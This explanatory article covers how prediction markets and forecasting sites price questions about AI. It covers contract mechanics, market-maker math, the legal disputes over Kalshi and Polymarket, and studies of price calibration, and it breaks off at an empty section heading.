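# Prediction markets and conditional forecasts about AI

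## What a prediction market is and where AI questions are traded

A prediction market is an exchange on which people trade claims about future events. The standard claim, a contract, pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. Before the event, it trades between 0 and 100 cents, and traders and journalists commonly read that price as a probability, so 30 cents means a 30% chance. US regulators call such claims "event contracts". The Commodity Exchange Act, the statute that governs them, does not define the term. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the federal regulator of derivatives, has used it since at least 2008 for contracts on the outcome of an event, often with an all-or-nothing payoff, according to the agency's *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

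### One contract from start to finish

Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether a certain AI company will release its next model before 1 July. Before trading opens, the exchange writes rules that define a release, set the deadline, and name the source that will settle the matter. A trader who thinks the release is likely buys 100 Yes contracts at 30 cents each, for $30. For the trade to happen, someone else must buy 100 No contracts at 70 cents each, for $70. The No contracts pay $1 each if the deadline passes without a release. The exchange holds the combined $100 and pays it, less fees, to whoever owns the winning contracts at the end.

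If the company announces a test version in April and Yes rises to 45 cents, the buyer can sell early for $45 and keep a $15 profit, whatever happens afterwards. Holding until the end brings either $100, a profit of $70, or nothing, a loss of $30. If we ignore fees and the months the money is tied up, buying at 30 cents is profitable on average only if the true chance of a release is above 30%, which is why people often read prices as probabilities.

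Large exchanges match traders through an order book, a list of standing offers to buy and sell, each with a price and a quantity. If the highest offer to buy is 29 cents and the lowest offer to sell is 31 cents, observers usually read the midpoint, 30 cents, as a 30% probability. Some platforms instead use an automated market maker, a formula that always quotes a price and adjusts it after every trade, so traders don't have to wait for another person to take the other side.

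A market's liquidity is how much people can trade before the price changes appreciably. In a liquid market, a $10,000 order might move the price by less than a cent, while in an illiquid one, a $200 order might move it from 30 to 40 cents. After a trade like that, the market's probability is more or less one person's opinion.

The last step is resolution, the ruling on whether the event happened and who gets paid. On Kalshi, the largest US exchange, a staff member applies the written criteria, as Scott Alexander describes in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. Polymarket, its main rival, leaves the ruling to holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA, who stake their coins and vote. Voters on the losing side forfeit coins to the winners, so all of them have a reason to vote the way they expect the others to, and the true answer is the obvious one to agree on.

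That works most of the time, but rules can't foresee everything. In January 2026, US forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and the US government announced that it would run the country. Polymarket had a contract on whether the United States would invade. Its rules defined an invasion as an offensive "intended to establish control over any portion of Venezuela", and the contract resolved No. Astral Codex Ten treats this and most similar disputes as honest ambiguity rather than failures of the system, which seems fair. Still, anyone who read the price as the chance of a US attack misread it, because the price reflected the chance of an invasion as the contract defined it.

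### Calibration and the Brier score

A single outcome can rarely show that a probability was wrong. An event priced at 70% should fail to happen about three times in ten, so judging prices requires many contracts. The first thing to check is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 70% of all events priced at 70% should happen.

Calibration is not enough by itself, because a forecaster can achieve it while knowing very little. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, also rewards telling likely events from unlikely ones. It is the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if the event happens and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. Take ten forecasts of 70%, of which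 seven come true:

(7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21

The forecasts here are perfectly calibrated, but their score is only slightly better than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to every question. A forecaster who gave 95% to each of the seven events that happened and 5% to each of the other three would have scored 0.0025.

Brier scores also depend on how hard the questions are, so a comparison of two platforms is fair only if both have forecast the same questions. A study of Kalshi and Polymarket in the magazine Asterisk (2026) could not compare them with unpaid forecasting sites because too few questions overlapped.

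### Exchanges, play money and Metaculus

Four names recur in discussions of AI forecasts, and the numbers they publish come from different processes.

| Platform | What participants stake | What the published number is | Who resolves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi | Dollars | A price from an order book | Kalshi staff |
| Polymarket | Money, traditionally as cryptocurrency | A price from an order book | A vote of UMA holders |
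| Manifold | Play money | A price, mostly from an automated market maker | Usually the user who wrote the question |
| Metaculus | Reputation | A weighted pool of forecasts | Metaculus staff |

Kalshi and Polymarket are real-money exchanges that choose which questions to list. Kalshi opened in July 2021 under CFTC supervision. Polymarket developed offshore, where it could offer contracts on wars and other subjects that US regulators disliked, and has since added a US platform.

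People on Manifold bet with a virtual currency called mana. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Prediction Markets* reported in January 2024 that users could buy mana with real money and give it to charity, but could not cash it out. Any user can write a question, so Manifold has questions on subjects that no commercial exchange would list, including many about AI. The quality of the questions varies with their authors, and many attract only a few bettors.

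Metaculus is a forecasting site where participants submit probabilities or dates instead of trading, so it is not a prediction market, though it is often called one. A model that gives some forecasters more weight than others combines the submissions into a "community prediction", and the site scores participants once the answer is known. On an exchange, a trader who is sure that 30% is too low can keep buying until the price rises or the money runs out. A Metaculus user with the same conviction submits one forecast among hundreds, and its effect on the community prediction depends on the site's weighting, not on how much the user would risk. However, Metaculus users don't have to lock up money for ten years to forecast an event ten years away, which is a considerable advantage for questions about advanced AI.

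### From Iowa to Kalshi

Modern prediction markets began in 1988, when economists at the University of Iowa opened what became the Iowa Electronic Markets, where students and later the public traded small sums on presidential elections. Around the same time, the economist Robin Hanson began to argue for betting markets on scientific controversies. In 2000 he proposed "futarchy", a form of government in which markets would be used to judge whether policies deliver what their backers promise. DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, funded a more modest version called the Policy Analysis Market, which Hanson helped design. Traders would have used it to forecast political and economic developments in the Middle East, but in July 2003 two senators denounced it as a scheme for betting on terrorism, and the Pentagon cancelled it the next day. Some academics continued to support the idea.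 According to Asterisk, Kenneth Arrow, Daniel Kahneman and other scholars issued a statement in favour of such markets in 2007, and Google, Microsoft and the CIA ran small internal trials. Trading reached a much larger scale with the 2024 presidential election. *How the 2026 Midterms Played Out on Kalshi and Polymarket* (Radde, 2026), a Pew Research Center analysis, put trading on the 2024 elections at $8.5 billion across the two exchanges, nearly $8 billion of it on the presidency.

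### Size and legal status in late 2026

Elections have since become a minor part of the business. The 2026 midterms drew $2.7 billion, by Radde's count, less than the $3.1 billion that people had already traded on the 2028 elections. The venture capital firm a16z, an investor in Kalshi, put total volume across all topics at a record $123.6 billion for October 2026, up 58% on September and more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to Basis Desk's *Prediction Markets Hit Record $123.6B October Volume* (2026). That figure is notional volume, which normally counts each contract at its $1 face value even if it trades at 5 cents, so the cash involved is much smaller. Kalshi has most of the trade, with 80.5% of the $19.46 billion in one week of September, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026). Polymarket's US platform handled about $14.77 billion in October,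 according to EconoTimes' *Polymarket Reports a $1.8 Billion Revenue Pace as U.S. Trading Climbs* (2026), which also relayed reports of a federal investigation into the company.

Most of this trading is gambling on sport. An essay in Asterisk attributes roughly 90% of Kalshi's volume to sport, and more than 80% of Polymarket's to sports, cryptocurrency prices and elections combined. Its author, a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, now runs a company that provides AI forecasts, and so has some stake in judging the exchanges inadequate. The essay classed 6,797 of about 194,000 markets between January 2024 and early March 2026 as potentially useful to anyone besides the bettors. These attracted about $466 million a month at the end of the period. The money was spread very unevenly, with an average of $1 million per market and a median of $42,000.

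Sports contracts are also why the legal position remains unsettled. Kalshi contends that its sports contracts are "swaps", a class of derivative under federal law, and that state gambling laws therefore do not apply to them. Many states consider Kalshi an unlicensed bookmaker. New Jersey took the dispute to the Supreme Court on 2 September (NPR, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). *39 States, the Cabazon Band and the NFL Ask the Supreme Court* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that 39 states and the District of Columbia have urged the justices to hear the case. By 9 November, three federal appeals courts had ruled, splitting two to one, and three petitions were pending at the Supreme Court, according to *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* (2026) by the law professor Steve Vladeck. He expects the Court to step in, perhaps this term. In late October,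 Utah prosecutors charged Kalshi and its two co-founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC had sued the state to stop it from enforcing its gambling laws against the company.

The CFTC now sides with Kalshi, but it previously fought the company in court over election contracts, and in June 2024 it proposed rules classifying more kinds of event contract as contrary to the public interest. After the change of president, it dropped its appeal in May 2025 and withdrew the proposal in February 2026, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). Donald Trump Jr., the president's son, is a paid adviser to both Kalshi and Polymarket, according to The Intercept's *Prediction Markets Have a Lock on the Midterms* (2026). The CFTC has also proposed writing its "exclusive jurisdiction" over sports, politics and culture contracts into its own rules, according to Law360's *CFTC Proposes Rules To Codify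 Prediction Market Authority*.

On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a final rule on public-interest determinations (Newsroom America, *CFTC Approves Final Rule on Event Contracts Involving Enumerated Activities*, 2026). The rule sets out how the agency will judge contracts tied to terrorism, war, gaming or unlawful acts, and takes effect 60 days after publication (CoinLab, *CFTC finalizes public-interest test for prediction markets*, 2026). A contract on the release date of an AI model falls well outside those categories, but one on an AI-assisted terrorist attack would probably fall within them.

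### The AI questions on offer

AI markets are tiny compared with sports markets. Asterisk found dozens of AI markets on the two exchanges up to March 2026, with $25 million in total volume. The most visible were about which company would have the top model on a given date. Over the same period, people traded $288 million on whether the US government would shut down.

Model rankings suit an exchange because contracts on them settle quickly and from a public source. Kalshi's "Best AIs this week?" contracts resolve by the leaderboard of Arena, a site where visitors vote on which of two models gave the better answer. Asterisk harshly criticizes these contracts, arguing that a week is too short to inform any decision and that votes are a poor measure of ability. Company events are equally convenient because there is rarely much dispute over whether a company has listed its shares or appointed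 a new chief executive. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, traders on Polymarket and Manifold were betting within hours on whether he would return. Contracts on legislation work much the same way. In 2024 Manifold users bet mana, the site's currency, on whether California's SB 1047, a bill to impose safety duties on developers of the largest models, would become law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September, and the market resolved to No.

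Questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, run for years, and someone has to invent a test to settle them. A well-known question on Metaculus is when a developer will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. AI Impacts compared it with two Manifold markets on when human-level AI will arrive, both with few bettors, and found forecasts between 2031 and 2038. Those forecasts are from January 2024 and are now only of historical interest.

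Questions about catastrophe are even further from what an exchange would normally list. Metaculus has a long-running series on whether some disaster will kill at least a tenth of humanity before 2100, with a companion question on whether AI would be the cause. Manifold users bet mana on whether AI will wipe out humanity by a given year, though no one who bet yes could collect if it did.

The exchanges where most of the money is traded carry few of the more important questions about AI. In January 2026 Astral Codex Ten listed forecasts that important disagreements depend on, including whether current methods will lead all the way to AGI and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. Many such questions are about the distant future, depend on another event happening first, or are hard to resolve, and the exchanges were doing very well without them.

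## How trading turns scattered beliefs into one price

Suppose a contract costs 30 cents and the event's true chance is 90%. Anyone who knows this can triple their money on average by buying. Each purchase pushes the price up, and buying stays profitable until the price nears 90 cents. Scott Alexander uses this example in his *Prediction Market FAQ*, with the 90% coming from the election forecaster Nate Silver. He concludes that a market cannot remain worse than a well-known expert for long, because people could get rich by betting on what the expert says. Traders who are often wrong lose money, which leaves them less able to move prices.

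A market price can be accurate even if most traders are biased or ill-informed. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) found that Kalshi's election trading came from areas that voted only 28% Republican, yet the direction of traders' bets was unrelated to local politics, and the prices they paid were fair on average. If they had simply backed their own side, prices would have leaned towards Kamala Harris. The study's explanation is that people who trade for profit set the price, provided they can bet enough. They could not on PredictIt, a small political exchange that limits each person's investment. Alexander estimated that correcting PredictIt's slight conservative lean would take about $85,000, when the site let nobody bet more than $850.

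### Manski's objection and the reply

A price of 40 cents doesn't necessarily mean that traders on average believe the chance is 40%, even if trading pushes prices in the right direction. The economist Charles Manski pointed out that researchers had assumed this without proving it. His paper *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2004) works out what one can infer from a price if traders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about their average winnings, and each has a fixed budget.

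In a market with three traders, the first has $600 and thinks an event has a 30% chance, the second has $300 and thinks 50%, and the third has $100 and thinks 70%. All three are risk-neutral, so each bets their whole budget whenever the price differs from their belief, however slightly. At 40 cents, the second and third traders spend $400 on 1,000 Yes contracts, and the first spends $600 on 1,000 No contracts at 60 cents. The two sides match, so 40 cents is the market price. If the second and third traders then became certain that the event would happen, the price would stay at 40 cents because they have already bet everything, even though the average belief, weighted by budget, would rise from 40% to 58%.

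In a large market of this kind, where rich and poor traders hold similar views, the price π settles at the point where a fraction π of traders have beliefs above π. Many sets of beliefs satisfy that condition. The average is lowest if the traders above the price are only just above it and everyone else thinks the event impossible, which gives π × π. It is highest if the traders above the price are certain and everyone else is only just below it, which gives π + (1 − π)π. The average belief therefore lies somewhere between

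π² and 2π − π²

Manski's example was a contract on whether Saddam Hussein would lose power by June 2003, which traded at 75 cents in October 2002. Under his assumptions, the average belief could have been anywhere from 56% to 94%. By the same reasoning, the average belief behind a 10-cent contract on an AI disaster could be anywhere from about 1% to about 19%. Manski suggested asking people for their probabilities directly, perhaps with a reward for accuracy.

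Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied that real traders do not bet everything they have on a small disagreement. They gave traders logarithmic utility, a standard way to model caution, in which doubling your wealth is worth the same to you whether you start with $100 or $100,000. A trader with wealth w and belief q then buys

w(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

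Yes contracts, or No contracts if the answer is negative. The bet grows in proportion to the disagreement, so strong opinions move the price more than weak ones. Purchases of Yes and No balance when the price equals the average belief weighted by wealth. For the three traders, that is

0.6 × 30% + 0.3 × 50% + 0.1 × 70% = 40%

| Trader | Wealth | Belief | Trade at 40 cents | Wealth if it happens | Wealth if it doesn't |
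|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $600 | 30% | 250 No for $150 | $450 | $700 |
| Second | $300 | 50% | 125 Yes for $50 | $375 | $250 |
| Third | $100 | 70% | 125 Yes for $50 | $175 | $50 |

The price happens to be the same as before, but it now changes when the traders' beliefs change. If the second and third traders became certain, it would rise to 58 cents. The current price still differs from the simple average of the traders' beliefs, which is 50%, because the first trader has most of the money.

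Wolfers and Zitzewitz also tried other levels of caution among traders. When beliefs were spread over a range of ten percentage points, the price was usually within about a point of the average belief. Prices were slightly too close to 0 or 100 cents when traders were more cautious, and slightly too close to 50 when they were bolder. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also looked at real beliefs, using an American football contest in which an average of 1,320 contestants per game stated probabilities. Prices on a real-money exchange were generally close to the contestants' average probability. Wolfers and Zitzewitz called Manski's assumptions a worst case, although Manski had suggested they might be a best case.

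Their reply is convincing for ordinary questions but weaker for many questions about AI, because the gap between price and average belief grows when people disagree widely and when prices are close to 0 or 100 cents. Both conditions are likely in a market on AI catastrophe. The model also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through their bets, which would hardly be true of AGI. Even when the price matches the average belief, that belief may be inaccurate.

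### How the market learns who to listen to

Weighting beliefs by wealth helps if wealth reflects past accuracy. Bettors with logarithmic utility follow the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets so that money grows as fast as possible over many bets. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) showed that if an event happens, each of these bettors' wealth is multiplied by their belief divided by the price. If the event happens, the first trader in the table goes from $600 to $600 × 0.30 / 0.40 = $450. If it doesn't happen, the multiplier is the bettor's probability for No divided by the price of No. This is Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given new evidence, with each trader's share of the wealth as the starting probability that the trader is right.

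If the three traders then faced a second question and held the same beliefs about it, the price would start at 44.5 cents after a Yes and 37 cents after a No, because the first bet moved money between them. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 bettors with fixed beliefs who bet on the same kind of event 150 times, and the price closely followed how often the event had occurred. They also proved that the market can never do much worse than its best trader. On a logarithmic measure of error, the total gap over any number of questions is at most ln(1/w), where w is the best trader's initial share of the wealth. For a trader who began with 1%, that limit is 4.6.

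All this learning depends on questions resolving. A weekly market on model rankings gives traders dozens of results a year, but a market on AGI by 2040 may not pay anyone for over a decade. Until it does, its richest traders are people who made their money elsewhere, perhaps by betting on football, and success there may be only weak evidence that they can forecast AGI.

### Hanson's market maker

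This section has so far assumed that every buyer finds a seller. Robin Hanson, whose futarchy proposal depends on markets for every policy question, saw that buyers would often find none. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson 2003) gives the extreme case, in which only one person has any information about an event and all the others are aware of their own ignorance. No one will bet against the informed person, so the price in an ordinary market won't reflect what that person knows.

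His solution was a sponsor who pays for an automated market maker that will trade with anyone. The version that became standard is the logarithmic market scoring rule, which Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, developed further. Chen and Pennock (2010), in *Designing Markets for Prediction*, describe it with a cost function. If traders hold y Yes shares and n No shares, each of which pays $1 if it wins, then

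C = b ln(e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

and anyone who buys shares pays the resulting increase in C. The current price of a Yes share is

e^(y/b) / (e^(y/b) + e^(n/b))

The sponsor chooses b, which sets the liquidity. Suppose b is 100 and no shares have been sold, so the price is 50 cents. A trader who believes the chance is 60% can profit by buying Yes until the price reaches 60 cents. This takes 100 × ln(0.6/0.4), or about 40.5 shares. They cost 100 × ln(1.25), or about $22.30, an average of 55 cents each. If the 60% estimate is right, the shares are worth 0.6 × 40.5 = $24.30 on average, and the expected gain is about $2.

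The trader has no reason to push the price past 60 cents. Raising it to 70 cents would mean buying 84.7 shares for $51.1, and if the true chance is 60%, those shares are worth only $50.8 on average. A risk-neutral trader who trades once does best by moving the price exactly to their own belief. Chen and Pennock note that someone who can trade repeatedly might do better by misleading others first.

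The sponsor can lose money, but only up to a known limit. C starts at b ln 2, so after any series of trades the sponsor has collected C − b ln 2. If the event happens, the sponsor owes y dollars. C is always greater than y, so the loss is always less than b ln 2, or about $69.3 when b is 100. The same limit applies if the event does not happen and the sponsor owes n dollars. The loss depends only on the first and last prices, however many trades there are, because in effect each trader pays off the previous one. If the price ends at 60 cents and the event happens, the sponsor loses $18.2.

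A larger b makes the market deeper and more expensive for its sponsor. With b at 10,000, moving the price from 50 to 60 cents would cost a trader about $2,231 and earn an average profit of about $201 if the true probability is 60%. The sponsor could lose up to $6,931. Chen and Pennock call the choice of b "more art than science". A few shares can swing the price if b is too small, and even heavy trading barely moves it if b is too large.

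Few of today's main platforms use Hanson's formula. Manifold uses a constant-product market maker, according to *Bootstrapping Liquidity in BTC-Denominated Prediction Markets* (2025). It sets prices so that trades keep the product of the quantities in a pool constant, and users find it easier to understand. Polymarket switched from an automated market maker to an order book, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). Order books can have subsidies too. Kalshi has one programme for professional market makers and another that rewards liquidity, according to *What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (2026). The paper warns that such support can make trading look easier on average while leaving slower and less informed traders worse off.

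### Why rational traders might not trade

Even when traders can find each other, they may trade little because each suspects that the other knows something they don't. *Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) proved that under certain conditions this suspicion stops trade altogether, a result economists call the no-trade theorem.

In one example, two people consider a one-dollar bet at even odds on whether something will happen. One would bet Yes and the other No. The world is in one of five situations, and each person can only partly tell which.

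| Situation | Probability | Chance of Yes | What the Yes bettor knows | What the No bettor knows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% | 1 or 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 20% | 25% | 1 or 2 | 2 or 3 |
| 3 | 10% | 50% | 3 or 4 | 2 or 3 |
| 4 | 20% | 75% | 3 or 4 | 4 or 5 |
| 5 | 25% | 20% | 5 | 4 or 5 |

Suppose the true situation is 3. The Yes bettor knows that it is 3 or 4 and calculates a two-thirds chance of Yes, while the No bettor knows that it is 2 or 3 and calculates a two-thirds chance of No. Both want the bet and will make it if they think no further.

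Each bettor can also consider the other's reasoning. In situation 1, the No bettor would know that Yes was 80% likely and would refuse. So if the Yes bettor knew only that it was situation 1 or 2, the No bettor's acceptance would mean it was 2, where Yes has a 25% chance. The Yes bettor should therefore refuse in both. Likewise, the Yes bettor would refuse in situation 5, so the No bettor should refuse in both 4 and 5. In situation 3, the Yes bettor knows that it is 3 or 4 and can infer from the No bettor's acceptance that it isn't 4. That leaves 3, where the chance is exactly even, so the bet offers no expected gain and anyone even slightly averse to risk would refuse it.

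The theorem needs strong assumptions. Traders must have no other reason to trade, such as insurance, and must already have made any bets justified by their earlier disagreements. They must all know that everyone finds the trade acceptable, know that the others know it, and so on without end. They must also agree on how to interpret new evidence, even if they began with different views. People who argue about AI often don't. One person may see a new benchmark record as a step towards AGI, while another sees it as proof that the benchmark was poor. These two people can bet against each other even after each has considered why the other is willing to bet.

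Still, the theorem poses a problem for anyone who wants prices to contain information. *More on Arrow's Explanatory Gap and the Milgrom-Stokey Argument* (2021) quotes Milgrom and Stokey's own statement of it: "Why do traders bother to gather information if they cannot profit from it?" For informed traders to profit, someone has to lose money to them, by accident or on purpose.

Some traders lose money by accident because they trade for fun, out of loyalty or from overconfidence. Economists call them noise traders, and their losses pay better-informed traders for their work. A sponsor who subsidises a market maker loses money on purpose. Chen and Pennock explain that traders could otherwise win only from each other, but the subsidy lets them profit as a group, so even fully rational people should want to trade. *Uniform-Loss Automated Market Making for Prediction Markets* (2026) treats the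 sponsor's losses as the price of the information that trading reveals.

Stock markets attract people saving for retirement as well as gamblers and professionals. In *Why prediction markets aren't popular*, published in Works in Progress, Nick Whitaker and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that prediction markets attract almost none of these savers because the markets don't create wealth as companies do. Shareholders can all gain in the long run, but every gain in a prediction market is someone else's loss, and the platform takes fees. Their essay, as quoted in *Prediction markets and the need for "dumb money" as well as "smart money"* (2024), adds that money in a bet cannot be in shares or earning interest at the bank. That leaves gamblers, whom Kalshi has found mainly in sport, and professionals who follow the gamblers.

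### Obscure AI questions

Few people would bet for fun on whether a mid-sized AI developer will publish an outside audit of its safety tests this year. Suppose a sponsor subsidizes a contract on that question using Hanson's rule with a b of $100, and the price is 50 cents. If a day of reading and phone calls would move a careful person's estimate to 60% or 40%, with equal probability, the expected profit from that work is about $2. Even someone who learned the answer for certain could make only about $69.

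This follows from a general relation in *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information*, a post on the forum LessWrong. A trader's expected profit from learning something is b times the amount of information it carries about the question, measured in the logarithmic units of information theory. To make that day of research worth $500, the sponsor would need a b of about $24,800 and would risk losing up to $17,200 on this one question. The sponsor pays for the research, but anyone can read the price for free, so there will be fewer sponsors than the value of the information justifies.

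Without a sponsor, wrong prices can persist. Alexander found that traders on Futuur, a small cryptocurrency exchange, were only 75% sure that humans would not reach Mars by 2024. He was close to certain that they would not, but the market held only about $100. He left the price alone because correcting it would have earned him about $33 after a year, assuming that the exchange survived. Long waits also deter traders on larger exchanges. If stocks return 5% a year, nobody should tie up money for a year to correct a 4% error. Alexander says this problem is especially bad for questions like whether AGI will arrive by 2050.

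Wrong prices also last longer where few people trade. *Crowds Believe in You* (2026) cites earlier research in which randomly placed trades on Manifold moved prices for weeks, with a larger effect in markets with fewer traders. Kalshi's weekly COVID-19 markets, which opened in 2021, were the kind of serious market experts had asked for, but they attracted only about $8,000 each, according to Asterisk. One gave a 3% chance that German cases would exceed 35,000 in a late December week, shortly before the Omicron variant arrived. Cases did exceed that number. Asterisk also observes that enough traders turn up only once a story is already big, which makes these markets better at following known risks than at finding new ones. The same weakness would apply to an unfamiliar danger from AI.

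Better information is of little use until people can trade on it. In the simulations of *The Market Is the Reward* (2026), perfecting the market's liquidity before anything else raised its overall performance score by 0.37. Perfecting traders' information raised the score by only 0.09 when done first, but by 0.33 when done last.

AI may make small trading profits worth pursuing by making research much cheaper. The Asterisk author's company had language models trading on a play-money market in January 2024, and he reports that they outperformed most human traders. A $2 expected profit won't pay a person for a day's reading, but it could pay for software that does the same reading for 50 cents. A sponsor could then support a hundred obscure questions with a maximum total loss of about $6,900.

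## How accurate the prices have been

Kalshi and Polymarket make their trading records available, and several large studies have used them to check hundreds of millions of prices against what later happened. The studies agree that a price is usually a fair estimate of a probability and that some kinds of price are predictably too high or too low, but they agree less about which kinds.

### What 70 cents has meant

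Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, examined 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on the two exchanges, up to the end of 2025. The method works with odds, meaning the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A price of 70 cents corresponds to odds of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. For each group of trades, Le found the numbers a and b that best fitted the outcomes in

log(actual odds) = a + b × log(odds implied by the price)

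Perfect calibration would give a = 0 and b = 1. If a is not zero, events happen more often, or less often, than prices imply across the board. If the slope b is above 1, prices are too close to 50 cents, and if it is below 1, they are too far from it. When a is zero, a price p corresponds to a probability of

p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b)

Le sorted Kalshi's trades by subject, time left before closing and trade size, excluding trades priced below 5 cents or above 95 cents. The table gives the slopes by subject at five of the study's nine horizons.

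| Subject | Under 1 hour | 3–6 hours | 24–48 hours | 2 days–1 week | Over 1 month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 |
| Sports | 1.10 | 0.90 | 1.08 | 1.04 | 1.74 |
| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.07 | 1.21 | 1.12 | 1.36 |
| Finance | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.82 | 1.07 | 1.20 |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.07 | 0.96 |

Political prices were too close to 50 cents at almost every horizon. With a slope of 1.83, a 70-cent contract a week before closing corresponds to a probability of about 83%. Le found the same pattern on Polymarket, where the average slope for politics was 1.45. A check that did not use the formula gave a similar result. Political events priced at 75 cents on Kalshi happened about 89% of the time. This is compatible with the earlier finding that Kalshi's election prices were not biased towards either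 party, because a market can underprice the leading candidate whichever party they belong to.

Political prices were still informative. Politics had the best Brier score of the six subjects, 0.119 against 0.185 for sports, because its prices differed more between events that happened and events that didn't. Sports prices were much better calibrated, but they differed less between winners and losers because close games are hard to predict.

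Le tentatively attributes the political pattern to politics attracting people with strong and opposite convictions, whose bets keep the price near the middle. Fees are an unlikely cause, since they averaged roughly 1.2 to 1.3 cents per contract in every subject. A researcher on a more critical study of political markets told DL News that much of the price movement came from traders reacting to each other rather than to political news.

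In every subject, the slope varies with the time left before closing. Averaged over all groups of trades, it was 0.99 in the last hour and 1.32 more than a month before closing. Trade size seems to matter only in politics. On Kalshi, the slope was 1.74 for political trades of over 100 contracts and 1.19 for single-contract trades, although economists usually expect large trades to carry more information. The effect was smaller on Polymarket, where it could be zero once related trades are taken together, so it may have more to do with Kalshi than with large bets in general.

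Weather prices erred in the opposite direction. They were too extreme in the last two days before the markets closed, perhaps because traders overreact to forecasts. Qiu and Qiu (2026), in *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets*, found this error in contracts on the day's highest temperature in ten cities. Six hours before the peak, temperature ranges priced between 75 and 95 cents won about ten percentage points less often than their prices implied. In July 2026, betting against such favourites in the last 12 hours would have returned 51% after fees. That estimate comes from 184 trades, has an uncertainty range of about 2% to 103%, and ignores the gap between buying and selling prices.

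### Long shots and favourites

A slope above 1 is a version of the favourite–longshot bias, in which bettors pay too much for unlikely outcomes and too little for likely ones. Researchers have described it at racetracks since 1949. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2026) found it on Kalshi, in daily prices from the last ten days of 46,282 contracts that closed between 2021 and April 2025. On average, people who bought contracts for less than 10 cents lost over 60% of their money, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit.

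A small error in the probability is enough to cause such a loss. If a 5-cent contract wins 2% of the time, its buyers lose 60% of their money on average, although the price is off by only three percentage points. A 95-cent contract that wins 98% of the time is off by the same amount, and its buyers earn about 3%. The ratio of the price to the true probability matters to someone using the price to decide how seriously to take a small risk, because a 5% chance of a disaster justifies considerably more spending on prevention than a 2% chance.

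The bias was about as strong in heavily traded markets as in most thinly traded ones. It hurt both makers, who post offers, and takers, who accept them. On average, makers lost about 10% per contract and takers lost 31%. Bürgi and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a model where traders disagree modestly and slightly overestimate small probabilities.

*Makers and Takers* also found that the bias in politics was among the weakest, too weak to distinguish from zero, whereas Le found that politics had the worst calibration. The results may differ because the two studies weighted and selected prices differently. Bürgi and colleagues used one price a day for each contract, while Le's slopes gave more weight to contracts with more trading. About two-thirds of the prices in *Makers and Takers* were below 10 or above 90 cents, and Le left out the most extreme prices in those ranges.

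The way returns are averaged can turn a loss on long shots into a gain. *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe, 2026) examines 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026. Money spent on contracts priced below 10 cents lost 19%, with a margin of error from a 47% loss to an 8% gain. When every contract counts equally, the loss was 6%. But Polymarket often lists many contracts under one event, such as a separate contract for each presidential candidate, and when every event counts equally, long shots gained 4%. Long shots tended to have worse returns in events with many contracts, and those events count for more when the average is taken over contracts.

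Contracts at 90 cents and above made a small profit under any of these methods. The full bias, with long shots losing and favourites gaining, was clearest in politics and cryptocurrency and did not appear in sports. Even a nearly certain bet can lose if someone interferes with the outcome. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) found that sides priced above 90 cents in Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contracts normally lost 1% of the time, but lost 34% of the time when a late burst of Bitcoin trading ran against them.

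Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found losses on long shots among experienced accounts and in markets without fees, so inexperience and fees cannot fully explain them. Dubach (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Decentralized Prediction Market*, points instead to a shortage of people willing to quote prices on the cheapest contracts, which leaves a wide gap between buying and selling prices. On long-running questions, the cost of waiting for a payout also discourages people from selling an overpriced long shot.

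Felix Reichenbach and Martin Walther analysed more than 124 million Polymarket trades and concluded that prices there are "good estimates of the probabilities of future events", according to Investment Officer. They also found that people trade too much in Yes and in whichever option the site shows by default. Polymarket's chief executive has publicized that the market's favourites won 26 of 28 Golden Globes. That doesn't test calibration, because it leaves out how high the prices were. If every favourite had been priced at 60 cents, 26 wins would mean that the prices were much too low.

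### Markets against economists

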